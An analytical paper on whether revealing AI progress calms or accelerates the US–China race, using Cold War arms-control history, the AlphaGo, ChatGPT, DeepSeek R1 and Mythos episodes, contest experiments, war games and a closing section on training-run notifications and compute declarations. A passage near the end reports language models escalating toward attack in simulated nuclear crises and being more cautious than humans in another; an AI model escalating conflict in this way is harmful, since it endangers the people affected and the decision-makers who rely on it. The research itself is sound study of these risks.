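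Advance notice of a launch prevents alarm only if it reaches the radar operators. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that alarmed Russian radar operators. Norway had informed Russia in advance, but nobody had told the operators.

New START, which entered into force in 2011, required far more disclosure. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as the treaty counted them, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged full data twice a year, notified each other when they moved a missile or changed its status, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. By February 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications, or nearly six a day, and carried out 328 inspections.

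Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, while the United States was arming Ukraine against the Russian invasion, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The United States then stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits and keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

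Launch notices thus survived a breakdown in relations that ended the much more detailed exchange of data under New START. The notices take little effort and protect the sender as well as the receiver, whereas the New START data were part of a political bargain that Moscow could suspend in protest. It is harder to show that the notices prevented anything, because neither country has mistaken a test for an attack and retaliated, either before 1988 or since.

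### China's preference for opacity

China never joined these treaties. For decades it kept a small nuclear force, promised not to use it first, and concealed its size and location. An attacker that doesn't know how many missiles China has can't be confident of having destroyed them all, so for a country with a small force, even the total is vulnerability information.

Secrecy also leaves room for others to assume the worst. In 2021, independent American researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos under construction in northern China. American commanders cited the silos as evidence of a dramatic expansion of China's nuclear arsenal. The Chinese government did not say how many it would fill or why it wanted them.

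China has been more willing to give notice of launches than to have its weapons counted. In 2009, China and Russia agreed to notify each other before certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. In September 2024, China also warned the United States before test-firing an ICBM into the Pacific, although no standing agreement required it to. Because Russia was a partner rather than China's main rival, the 2009 agreement is limited evidence of what Beijing would accept from Washington. But it does show that a government can oppose counting weapons and still agree to announce events such as launches.

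### What states choose to reveal

A government that reveals a secret capability may impress its rival but also help the rival defeat it. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long study this choice during long peacetime competitions. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that could be duplicated and that the rival may not be able to counter.

Gilpatric's speech broadly fits this pattern. The Soviet Union could not quickly erase the American lead, so announcing it seemed safe. Gilpatric did not describe how satellites had found the missiles, which would have been riskier because it could have taught the Soviet Union how to hide them. The Cuban deployment, though, was a kind of countermeasure Washington had not foreseen.

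By the same reasoning, a government whose AI had found a single flaw in a rival's network would probably keep quiet, because the rival would repair the flaw. A government whose AI could find new flaws faster than the rival could repair them would have much less to lose by advertising that ability. Governments might therefore demonstrate their most durable capabilities and conceal the ones that a rival could easily counter.

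States sometimes disclose a capability in order to speed up a rival's spending. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal part of a capability to make competitors waste money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand.

### Testing the race model against the record

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate their model, in which a race is dangerous when it is close and public, or when a wide gap is hidden. However, the details of the cases do not fit the model neatly.

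**The ICBM race** is their example of a wide, hidden gap. In their account, the United States took risks because it believed it was behind. This fits the late 1950s, but it doesn't explain why the United States kept building after learning it was ahead, when their model predicts it would relax. They also suggest that the United States might have held back if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims to be ahead. But those claims were false, and proof of a real Soviet lead might have caused even more alarm.

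The space race was close and public, and it fits the model best. But the evidence is mainly that the United States sped up, whereas the model predicts that a competitor will cut safety.

Some cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of a wide, public gap in capabilities. They argue that most countries stay out of the nuclear race because they can see how far behind they are, and that most nuclear powers' stockpiles are public. But several nuclear powers, including China and Israel, do not publish theirs. Countries without the bomb also had other reasons for restraint, such as American protection and the threat of sanctions.

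**South Africa's nuclear programme** is their example of a small, hidden gap, and they credit secrecy with avoiding a race. But none of South Africa's neighbours had a programme that could have competed with it. The secrecy was also incomplete, and exposure restrained the programme in 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert and pressure from both superpowers led South Africa to abandon a planned test.

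### From missiles to software

The episodes are closer to one connected case involving two countries than to independent tests of what transparency does. Sputnik made the missile gap believable, the gap helped Kennedy win office, and his administration's correction of it led to Gilpatric's speech. Even with access to many of the archives, historians still disagree about why Khrushchev made a single decision.

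The record probably also understates how often information reassures governments. A government that stays calm after seeing accurate evidence leaves historians little to study compared with the crises and missile buildups that panic can cause.

These lessons are even less certain when applied to AI. ICBM launchers stayed in place, and American analysts in 1961 assumed that a launch site would take about 18 months to prepare, so a photograph could remain useful for months. Large data centres also stay in place and take a long time to build, but what runs inside them can change overnight.

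Photographing a missile did not help anyone build one, but a rival with access to a strong AI model may be able to distil it. During the Cold War, governments mostly decided what to announce about their weapons, while companies make most AI announcements.

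## What followed when AI progress was revealed

Companies have surprised a rival country several times by showing how far their AI had advanced. Because the dates are known, one can compare what the rival did before and after each surprise, a little like a natural experiment. The comparison is rough because there have been only a handful of surprises, and both governments already had AI plans when most of them came.

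### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, whom many regarded as the best Go player of the previous decade. The match made DeepMind's progress widely known. It revealed less about how the program worked, because DeepMind had already explained in *Nature* that January how it learned from human experts' games and then from playing itself.

China reacted within weeks. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of the year just after the AlphaGo match. In April, military researchers held a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually learns from other countries' wars, but *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes PLA strategists who drew lessons from this board game. They thought AI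 could take on a central role in command decisions, and some expected fighting to become too fast for people to follow.

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Censors forbade Chinese websites to show the match live. On 20 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", according to Ding, and said the Go defeats had influenced the plan's ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. Both accounts come from the same New York Times article, so they depend on what two unnamed people said.

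Chinese officials had already been moving towards such a plan. A 2015 initiative called Internet Plus was closely tied to AI, and a robotics plan appeared in April 2016, too soon after the first match to be a response to it. In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol lost, the government announced 15 technology megaprojects, but it did not add AI to the list until February 2017. Between those two dates, the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and some analysts noticed similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. American policy papers may have shaped the plan as much as AlphaGo did.

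China also had domestic reasons for its AI plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, point to the cost of healthcare in an ageing country and to transport in crowded cities. They also think the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and pushed the plan to stay relevant. AlphaGo probably helped people who already wanted funding for AI to get it.

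The best statistical evidence concerns the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Wenquan Xiao's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, draws on more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and finds that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in PLA publications about AI. Xiao used synthetic control, a method that combines cases the release did not affect into a comparison weighted to match the real trend before the release. Any later difference between the two is an estimate of the release's effect.

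Other events that drew attention to AI in 2016, such as the release of the White House reports, could have contributed to the same divergence. Writing articles also costs much less than buying weapons. The PLA had another reason to be interested in AI, the Third Offset strategy, which the Pentagon announced in 2014 as a plan to stay ahead of rivals through new technology. Ding writes that the Chinese military responded by investing more in AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which examines 140 Chinese articles, quotes an author at a state-owned electronics company who cited the strategy and wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up". A statement of American intentions prompted this response without any demonstration of what American AI could do.

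### ChatGPT and looser rules

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many in the Chinese Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, or even overtaken it in some areas. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind in a kind of AI that its officials had not been watching closely.

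At first, China's regulators carried on as before. In April 2023 they drafted a rule that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and model outputs, which was effectively impossible. After scholars objected publicly and companies lobbied quietly, regulators issued a much softer final version in July. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law.

The race models would predict that a laggard relaxes its rules to catch up. But the rules China relaxed were mostly about political content, so the change did not necessarily make Chinese AI models more dangerous. It is also impossible to isolate ChatGPT's effect. Washington had imposed sweeping chip controls only a month before, China's economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. Any of these would have given Beijing a reason to go easier on its technology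 companies.

### DeepSeek R1

American officials had a fair idea of the gap between US and Chinese AI before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI had told National Security Council members that it thought it was four to six months ahead. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared in September 2024. By that crude measure, DeepSeek was about four months behind, close to OpenAI's estimate.

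R1 caused alarm anyway. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained them, which revealed its methods as well as how close it was to American labs. Its models also seemed much cheaper to build than American ones, and the company had succeeded despite the chip controls. Officials who had heard that the lead was a few months may not have pictured what so small a gap would mean in practice.

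Investors and politicians drew nearly opposite conclusions. On 27 January, the American chip designer Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, largely because investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it showed the need for tighter chip controls, although he also thought R1 was roughly in line with steadily falling costs.

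After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward. This is good evidence that a disclosure can speed up a competitor, though it concerned product launches by a company competing for customers. OpenAI and its partners also announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, on 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, but a project of that size must have been planned earlier and was not a reaction to R1.

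In April 2025, the US government stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US rules. The Cairo Review traces a series of widening controls back to October 2022, so DeepSeek's R1 may have affected the timing of this step more than the direction of policy.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that Americans had drawn the wrong lesson. In their view, a country that is far ahead may reasonably race, but one that is level with its rival should prefer a truce, because it could easily lose. They add that if the rewards grow faster and faster as a lead widens, extra effort is worth least when the two sides are level. In models where a small lead reliably wins, however, a little extra effort matters most when the sides are level. Their advice also requires that a truce be available,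 and few people in Washington were discussing one in early 2025.

Singer and Sheehan think China's leaders were also surprised by their own developers' success with R1, which fits the pattern of companies knowing more than governments. Leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to use the technology. DeepSeek's free publication of its work also made the government more protective, and it began to treat what the company's staff knew as a possible state secret. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports, and officials told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

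### Mythos and the Chinese response

In early 2026, public comparisons suggested that the two countries were almost level in AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. Anthropic's Mythos models were then shown to be much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic kept the weights private, so Chinese developers learned that such a model was possible but not how to build it. They also learned that others might now be able to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

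In June, *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, had called Anthropic's Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, and that he wanted China to have its own. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private worry in Beijing about a model that China could not use. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

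These statements clearly express alarm, but none is a decision to spend more or move faster. Zhou's company would profit from a national effort to build a Chinese Mythos. Chen listed six dangers from AI and put the threat to the party's political security first, ahead of hacking. A budget or state programme explicitly justified by Mythos would be much stronger evidence of acceleration.

Chinese developers were already close to matching Mythos in some respects. In late June, TechNews, a Taiwanese outlet, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese systems had matched Mythos in some cybersecurity settings, and mentioned a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (*全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？*, 2026). Developers usually need many months to build a model, so Zhipu had probably begun before it knew about Mythos.

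Both governments also moved to restrict access to their own countries' models. *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因* (TechNews, 2026) reported that Washington put export controls on Mythos partly because of security concerns, and that a group linked to China had reportedly used the model. In July, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting access to their models. Fear of Mythos could explain this, but so could a wish to respond to the American restrictions with similar ones.

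US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a more hopeful interpretation. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he was right, the visible American lead made China willing to talk. He also told CNBC to expect a big jump in the next models from Google and OpenAI, which gave Beijing advance notice too.

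The timing doesn't support him very well. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, long before Mythos, and the second round never took place after Trump returned to office. Bessent wanted the new talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which both governments have reason to want regardless of who is ahead.

### Copying

A demonstration can alarm a rival but does not give it enough to copy a model. Distillation requires many of the stronger model's answers, which a rival can collect through an ordinary paid account but not from a published test score.

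OpenAI claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models, but published no evidence. In a memorandum before the May 2026 summit, the White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by actors based mainly in China. According to Fudan University, the memorandum called on government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence and coordinate their defences.

On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months through large-scale distillation, loopholes in the chip controls and computing power in other countries. In January, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had given a different explanation, that engineering skill and cost-effective scaling at companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had helped to narrow the gap.

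Both explanations could be true, and neither shows how much distillation has contributed. Anthropic was also calling for measures to slow China's AI development, so it had a reason to stress methods that Washington could block. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, American restrictions on access should work and that progress is less impressive than it looks.

If Chinese progress depends on distillation, Chinese models should do worst at skills for which their developers cannot query the best American model. Mythos offers one possible test, because Chinese companies had no ordinary access to it. Zhipu's results suggest that Chinese developers can come close to its performance without such access, unless they gained some through the China-linked group that reportedly had it. Distillation also cannot explain engineering achievements such as making DeepSeek-V4 run on Huawei's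 chips.

### How large the gap is

In January 2026, Hassabis said leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind" the best Western ones, according to Fudan University. A gap in months usually means the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current score. The American lead of 2.7% on Arena in March also suggested a small gap.

In May, though, Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us". He had recently spoken of "a step change in the power of one large language model", so the gap may have widened after March. But he also had a reason to stress the American lead before negotiating.

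Estimates of the gap in months depend on how fast the leader is improving. If a follower is 6 points behind and the leader gains 12 points a year, the gap is six months. If the leader speeds up to 24 points a year, the same 6-point gap is only three months. A government that hears "three months" could therefore underestimate how much more capable its rival's model is. The Arena figure has a different weakness because it measures which answers people prefer. Two models can score equally on it even if only one can hack into a bank.

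Broader measures differ on which country is ahead. In 2025, American companies released 50 notable AI models and Chinese companies released 30, but China leads in patents, publications and robotics, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index. A government can find grounds for confidence or alarm, depending on which figures it chooses.

Public comparisons also miss unreleased models, both American and Chinese. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, who says that Chinese companies have models the public cannot see, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

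### What open weights give away

Whether open weights calm a rival or help it depends largely on who releases them. The leading country learns its rival's position but few new methods when the trailing country publishes a model, while the trailing country learns both when the leader publishes one. Most of the important open releases have come from China, so Washington has learned a good deal about China's position while China has given away relatively little.

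DeepSeek's releases even lowered alarm at Anthropic. The Cairo Review reports that the company had apparently tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models for dangers to national security and concluded that they posed none. In May 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called DeepSeek's abilities over-hyped. Because the weights were public, others could check such a judgment. But Clark also said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it liked, which is an argument for keeping the chip controls. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and had reason to play it down.

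Ding had earlier tried to correct exaggerated claims that China was winning the AI race. In 2018, he built an index of each country's share of the world's AI potential, based on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only in data, which would have had to count more than four times as much as each other factor for the two countries to tie. Ding presented the index as a first attempt, and there is no sign that it slowed anyone down.

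A country that learns it is doing well may also feel less urge to race. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing loosens its control over AI companies when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. After R1 came out, it adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content, and within weeks an association opened that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. If this pattern holds, showing China that it is close to the frontier could make it more cautious, whereas the simplest race models predict less caution. The evidence is weak because much of the tightening was about controlling information. In addition, 16 Chinese companies made safety commitments around the time R1 came out, too early to be a response to it.

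Open weights mainly speed up those who could never afford to train a leading model. A Chinese province, a Chinese start-up or a foreign government can adapt DeepSeek's model for a fraction of the cost. Beijing gains influence from this, and Defense One (2025) describes how Chinese state media promoted the model as an alternative to Western AI. These benefits probably explain the openness more than any wish to reassure Washington. If the July meetings with Alibaba and ByteDance lead to closed models, American analysts will lose their best view of Chinese AI, and researchers can then check whether the analysts' estimates become more alarming.

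### Chips and money

Chip controls complicate nearly all of these cases. They gave DeepSeek a strong reason to train its models cheaply, so the low cost that shocked American investors may have resulted partly from American policy. They also gave Beijing a reason, unrelated to any particular model, to build up its own chip industry. By 2025, Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41% of AI accelerators shipped in China, according to Fudan University.

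The controls themselves may be a response to visible progress. In another part of his thesis, Wenquan Xiao argues that states tend to impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage, not when it is greatest. He thinks this is why Washington restricted chips as China came closer to technological independence. If so, a country that shows it is catching up invites an attempt to stop it. In this case, though, the relevant progress was in chipmaking and came before R1.

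Since then, Chinese successes have not always led to stricter American policy. In May 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each. The H200 is far better than the H20, which the department had blocked a year earlier. Yet shortly before the summit, as Fudan University notes, a House committee had advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to further restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. American policy seems to have been influenced by Nvidia's wish to sell chips as well as by fear of China.

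Commercial demand is an even larger complication in the United States. Private investment in AI there is about 23 times as large as in China, and most of it goes to companies competing with one another for customers. They would be building data centres quickly even if DeepSeek did not exist. In China, venture capital for AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, even though R1 came out in January. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models instead, much as they had rushed into AI after the 2017 plan.

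## What experiments and war games add

Nobody can observe what would have happened if DeepSeek had kept R1 secret in January 2025. Economists can study a similar question on a small scale by running the same contest several times and letting players see a rival's progress in only some versions. These experiments measure players' effort, which most of the race models hold fixed. Players can't gain ground by skimping on safety, so the experiments can't test the prediction that close rivals cut more corners when they can see each other's progress.

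### Hiding a rival's results

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) reports the most detailed test. Its 56 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Alaska, competed in pairs for a $40 prize. To attempt an innovation, a player drew a poker chip from a bag, and a green chip meant success. There was a 20% chance that the bag contained no green chips, so a player who drew a black chip couldn't tell whether the goal was impossible or the draw was unlucky. Each player could draw up to twice and received $6 for each draw they didn't use.

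In some versions of the game, but not in others, players learned between draws whether their rival had succeeded. The researchers also varied whether the first player to succeed took the whole prize or everyone who succeeded shared it, and how many of the chips in a good bag were green.

Disclosure mattered most when three-quarters of the chips in a good bag were green. In that case, a player who draws a black chip should lower the estimated chance that the goal is possible from 80% to 50%. If the rival has also drawn a black chip, the chance falls to 20%, and another draw is worth $3.75 on average, less than the $6 for stopping. Most subjects seem to have understood this. Among those who had failed, the share who tried again was lower when they knew the rival had also failed than when they didn't know the rival's result. The difference was about 43 percentage points in the winner-take-all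 version and about 48 when successful players shared the prize.

News of a rival's success had the opposite effect when players could still win a prize. In the shared-prize version, it proved that the goal was possible and made another draw worth $15, and players were much more likely to try again than after a rival's failure. They learned nothing about how to draw a green chip, so position information alone was enough to attract imitators. AI resembles the shared-prize version to the extent that a country can still benefit from building a powerful model second.

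The results clash with the theory that Deck and Kimbrough were testing. It predicted that disclosure would encourage second attempts in some winner-take-all contests, because a player who knew that the rival had failed would know that the prize was still available. But about as many subjects tried again in those contests without disclosure as with it. Many kept going when the odds favoured stopping. With three-quarters green chips and no news of the rival, another draw in the winner-take-all version was worth only about $2.30. So where disclosure seemed to discourage players, it was partly correcting their excessive persistence. A government that can't see its rival's failures might also waste money by persisting too long.

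All the subjects answered the private versions before the public ones, so practice may explain some of the difference, although they could go back and change their answers. They also wrote down in advance what they would do in each case, and officials who have just learned that a rival has overtaken them are unlikely to be as calm.

### Front-runners and followers

*Observing your competitor* (Ludwig and Lünser, 2012) describes a two-stage contest in which only some players could see how much effort their rival had made in the first stage. Among those who could, leaders tended to ease off and laggards to try harder, though leaders still made more effort. The wider the gap after the first stage, the less effort players made in the second.

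Effort is more like a government's AI budget than a test score. If states behaved like these players, revealing a narrow American lead in spending would make China spend more and the United States a little less, while revealing a very wide lead might reduce spending on both sides. But a player who eases off risks only prize money, while a government may think it is risking its security.

Other experiments look at races in which the gap itself changes. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, randomly paired players with complete information invested most when they were level, somewhat less when they were ahead, and least when they were behind. This is compatible with Ludwig and Lünser's results, since a laggard can try harder than before and still invest less than the leader.

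Players in the patent races also invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over from one competitor to another. The recipient may not save money by copying because a firm often needs expertise of its own, or "absorptive capacity", to use what it learns from others. A leak of AI methods could similarly give a rival both better techniques and a reason to spend more.

An earlier experiment gives less support to the idea that a visible lead makes a rival give up. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Christopher Harris and John Vickers's model of a multi-stage race. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, as predicted, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so the tie may not have been the reason. These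 results concern the size of the gap and do not show what would change if players couldn't see it.

Even experienced competitors may not behave as theory predicts. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams that started a two-stage tournament from unequal positions. Economists would expect the leading team to try harder or sabotage its rival, and the trailing team to take more risks because it has little to lose. The data supported none of these predictions, although the teams had clear incentives to win.

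Experiments with students can show that people adjust their effort when they learn how a rival is doing, and that whether they raise or lower it depends on what they learn. We can infer almost nothing about governments from the size of the effect among students, because governments have far more than $40 at stake and decide through committees over years.

### When disclosure includes the method

In an online tournament to write software for computational biology, organisers compared disclosing contestants' solutions partway through with disclosing them only at the end. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* reports that waiting attracted more entrants, effort and independent experimentation. However, contestants put much of that effort into poor approaches, and the overall results were worse.

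Effort and progress can therefore move in opposite directions. If a leading laboratory published its methods, its rivals might spend less on research and still advance faster, because they would waste less on approaches that don't work. Someone who judged arms-race stability by budgets alone would think the competition had become less intense.

This field experiment is closer to AI development than drawing chips from a bag, since contestants had to solve a technical problem and could reuse one another's work. But they had no reason to fear what a rival would do with better biology software, whereas a government that saved money by using an American method might spend it trying to overtake the United States.

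### Games with invited experts

War games add fear and the possibility of attack. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, four teams typically represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns the game's developers have seen. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the developers found that companies generally end up racing, and often give safety a low priority internally while stressing it to governments. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI.

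The companies' behaviour fits the race models, and the attacks are what one would expect from Powell's commitment problem. Both results depend on players accepting that such powerful AI is within reach, which real officials may doubt.

How much the teams could see of each other varied as the game unfolded, and the organisers did not set out to compare different levels of visibility. Espionage was widespread, so some teams presumably knew much more than others. A team might have attacked because it had good evidence of the leader's progress, or because it had none and feared the worst. The first would count against transparency and the second in its favour, but the reported patterns do not show which occurred.

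RAND's exercises put American decision-makers in a more specific situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They later learned that a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

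Participants questioned whether the claims were true and wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would speed up AI development, so the exercise offers some support for the view that news of a rival's programme accelerates the competition. But the news concerned a Chinese plan and a deadline, and included no evidence that China had achieved anything.

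The same information also led people to opposite conclusions. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants' views on the advantage of being first also affected how seriously they considered options that could damage crisis stability. This fits the race models' emphasis on decisiveness and enmity.

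Predd and colleagues cannot show what participants would have recommended without the intelligence reports, because all six runs used the same scenario. Also, no one played a Chinese government that could respond to American acceleration. A useful variation would give half the groups an accurate picture of Chinese progress and the other half only rumours. RAND has run enough exercises to make this practical. Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in the wider series. The total is more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per session.

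The players included policymakers, technologists and industry leaders, who know more than students about how Washington would handle such a crisis. They could still recommend risky options without facing the consequences. Girven says the aim is to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what they will do. The exercises are better evidence of which arguments would come up in a crisis than of which ones decision-makers would accept.

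Seeing what a rival is doing can also mislead. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The simulation was not about AI, and one misunderstanding doesn't show how often this happens. But it illustrates a weakness in Kreps's case for visible progress, because the Chinese team could see the American moves and still misjudged their purpose.

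### Language models as players

Researchers can run a war game with language models hundreds of times, changing only what one side knows about the other. If the models behaved like governments, this would answer the question about transparency much more precisely than a few sessions with officials.

There is little reason yet to assume that AI models respond to a crisis as people do. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compared a human team with an AI team in a simulated conflict over Taiwan, with each acting as the US National Security Council. The humans took aggressive steps early in the crisis, while the AI team was more cautious. Replacing people with a model in a war game could therefore make a capability disclosure look less provocative than it would be in reality.

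Human players are imperfect substitutes too. Americans played China in the exercise, and NSI warned that they might have been mirror-imaging, or assuming that Chinese leaders would reason as Americans do. *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, tried to avoid this problem by having an AI agent play China. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, while members of Congress from both parties played the United States. Past operations may help an agent imitate Chinese hacking, but they are a much weaker guide to how Chinese leaders would react to an American breakthrough in AI, because those leaders have faced so few.

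A small change in a game's design can also greatly change how models behave. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, a proof of concept in which language models represent the United States and China, cites research on a different game by Madmoun and Lahlou, who found that giving models a simple way to communicate raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. The US and Chinese governments have been able to communicate for decades without a comparable rise in cooperation. If a simulation introduced both a new disclosure and a new channel for discussing it, the channel alone might account for most of any reduction in tension.

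Models sometimes escalate in war games, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) argues that the source of this escalation still needs investigation. In the paper's game, AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. Until researchers find the source, an AI player's attack on a rival that has pulled ahead could be a response to the lead or a product of the model's training. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) notes that people have paid far more attention to AI as an aid to decision-makers than to whether it can play a realistic opponent.

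## Training-run notifications and compute declarations

A training-run notification is a notice to another party that a developer is training a large model or is about to. A compute declaration is a party's statement of how many AI chips it has, where they are, or how much computing it has used. Of all AI disclosures, these most resemble the launch notices and weapons data that Washington and Moscow exchanged. No agreement requires the United States and China to exchange either. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the alert system they were discussing in September 2026 would cover incidents that threaten national security.

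### What the sender could reveal

Disclosures could range from a bare notice that a training run above an agreed size has begun to the records of the run itself. More detail gives the rival a better view of the sender's position, but usually also reveals something about the sender's methods or vulnerabilities.

| What the sender discloses | Position | Method | Vulnerability | Could a rival check it? |
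|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: a run above a threshold | Whether a very large run is under way | Almost none | Almost none | Partly: large sites are visible, but not what they are doing |
| Size band | Rough scale of the run | Almost none | Almost none | Partly, from estimates of the largest sites |
| Start and end dates | When a new model might appear | Little | When an interruption would do most damage | Only with a meter or inspectors |
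| Total chips | National capacity | Little | Dependence on suppliers, if the count names chip types | Roughly, from production and sales records |
| Chips by site | How capacity is spread | Some, about how clusters are built | What to attack and where | Yes for large declared sites, but hidden ones may escape |
| Training records | Exact size and purpose of the run | A great deal | Flaws in code or data | Yes, if inspectors can repeat parts of the run |

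With yes-or-no notices, a government that trusted the system would also learn from the absence of a notice that its rival was not training anything above the threshold. This might reassure it more than any notice could. But that trust depends on being able to detect unreported runs.

A saboteur who knew the dates of a training run would know when to strike. American and Soviet launch notices also included dates, but the risk was smaller because a missile test is over within an hour, while a training run can last for months.

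A chip count is more sensitive if it names chip types. The CyberWire covered reports that DeepSeek may have trained a new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. A US official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If that is true, an honest Chinese list of chips by site would reveal that China has the banned chips. Beijing would find it easier to declare a single total in common units, without naming makers or models.

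### One run, three disclosures

The size of a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) and the time in seconds. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the sum is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the sender discloses this exact figure, a rival that has counted 100,000 chips and knows the run took 90 days can deduce the 40% utilisation. If the rival's own engineers manage only 30%, it learns that the sender gets a third more from the same hardware, though not how. In practice the deduction would be rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of a site's power capacity to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With an error that large in the chip count, the implied utilisation could be anywhere from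 29% to 56%.

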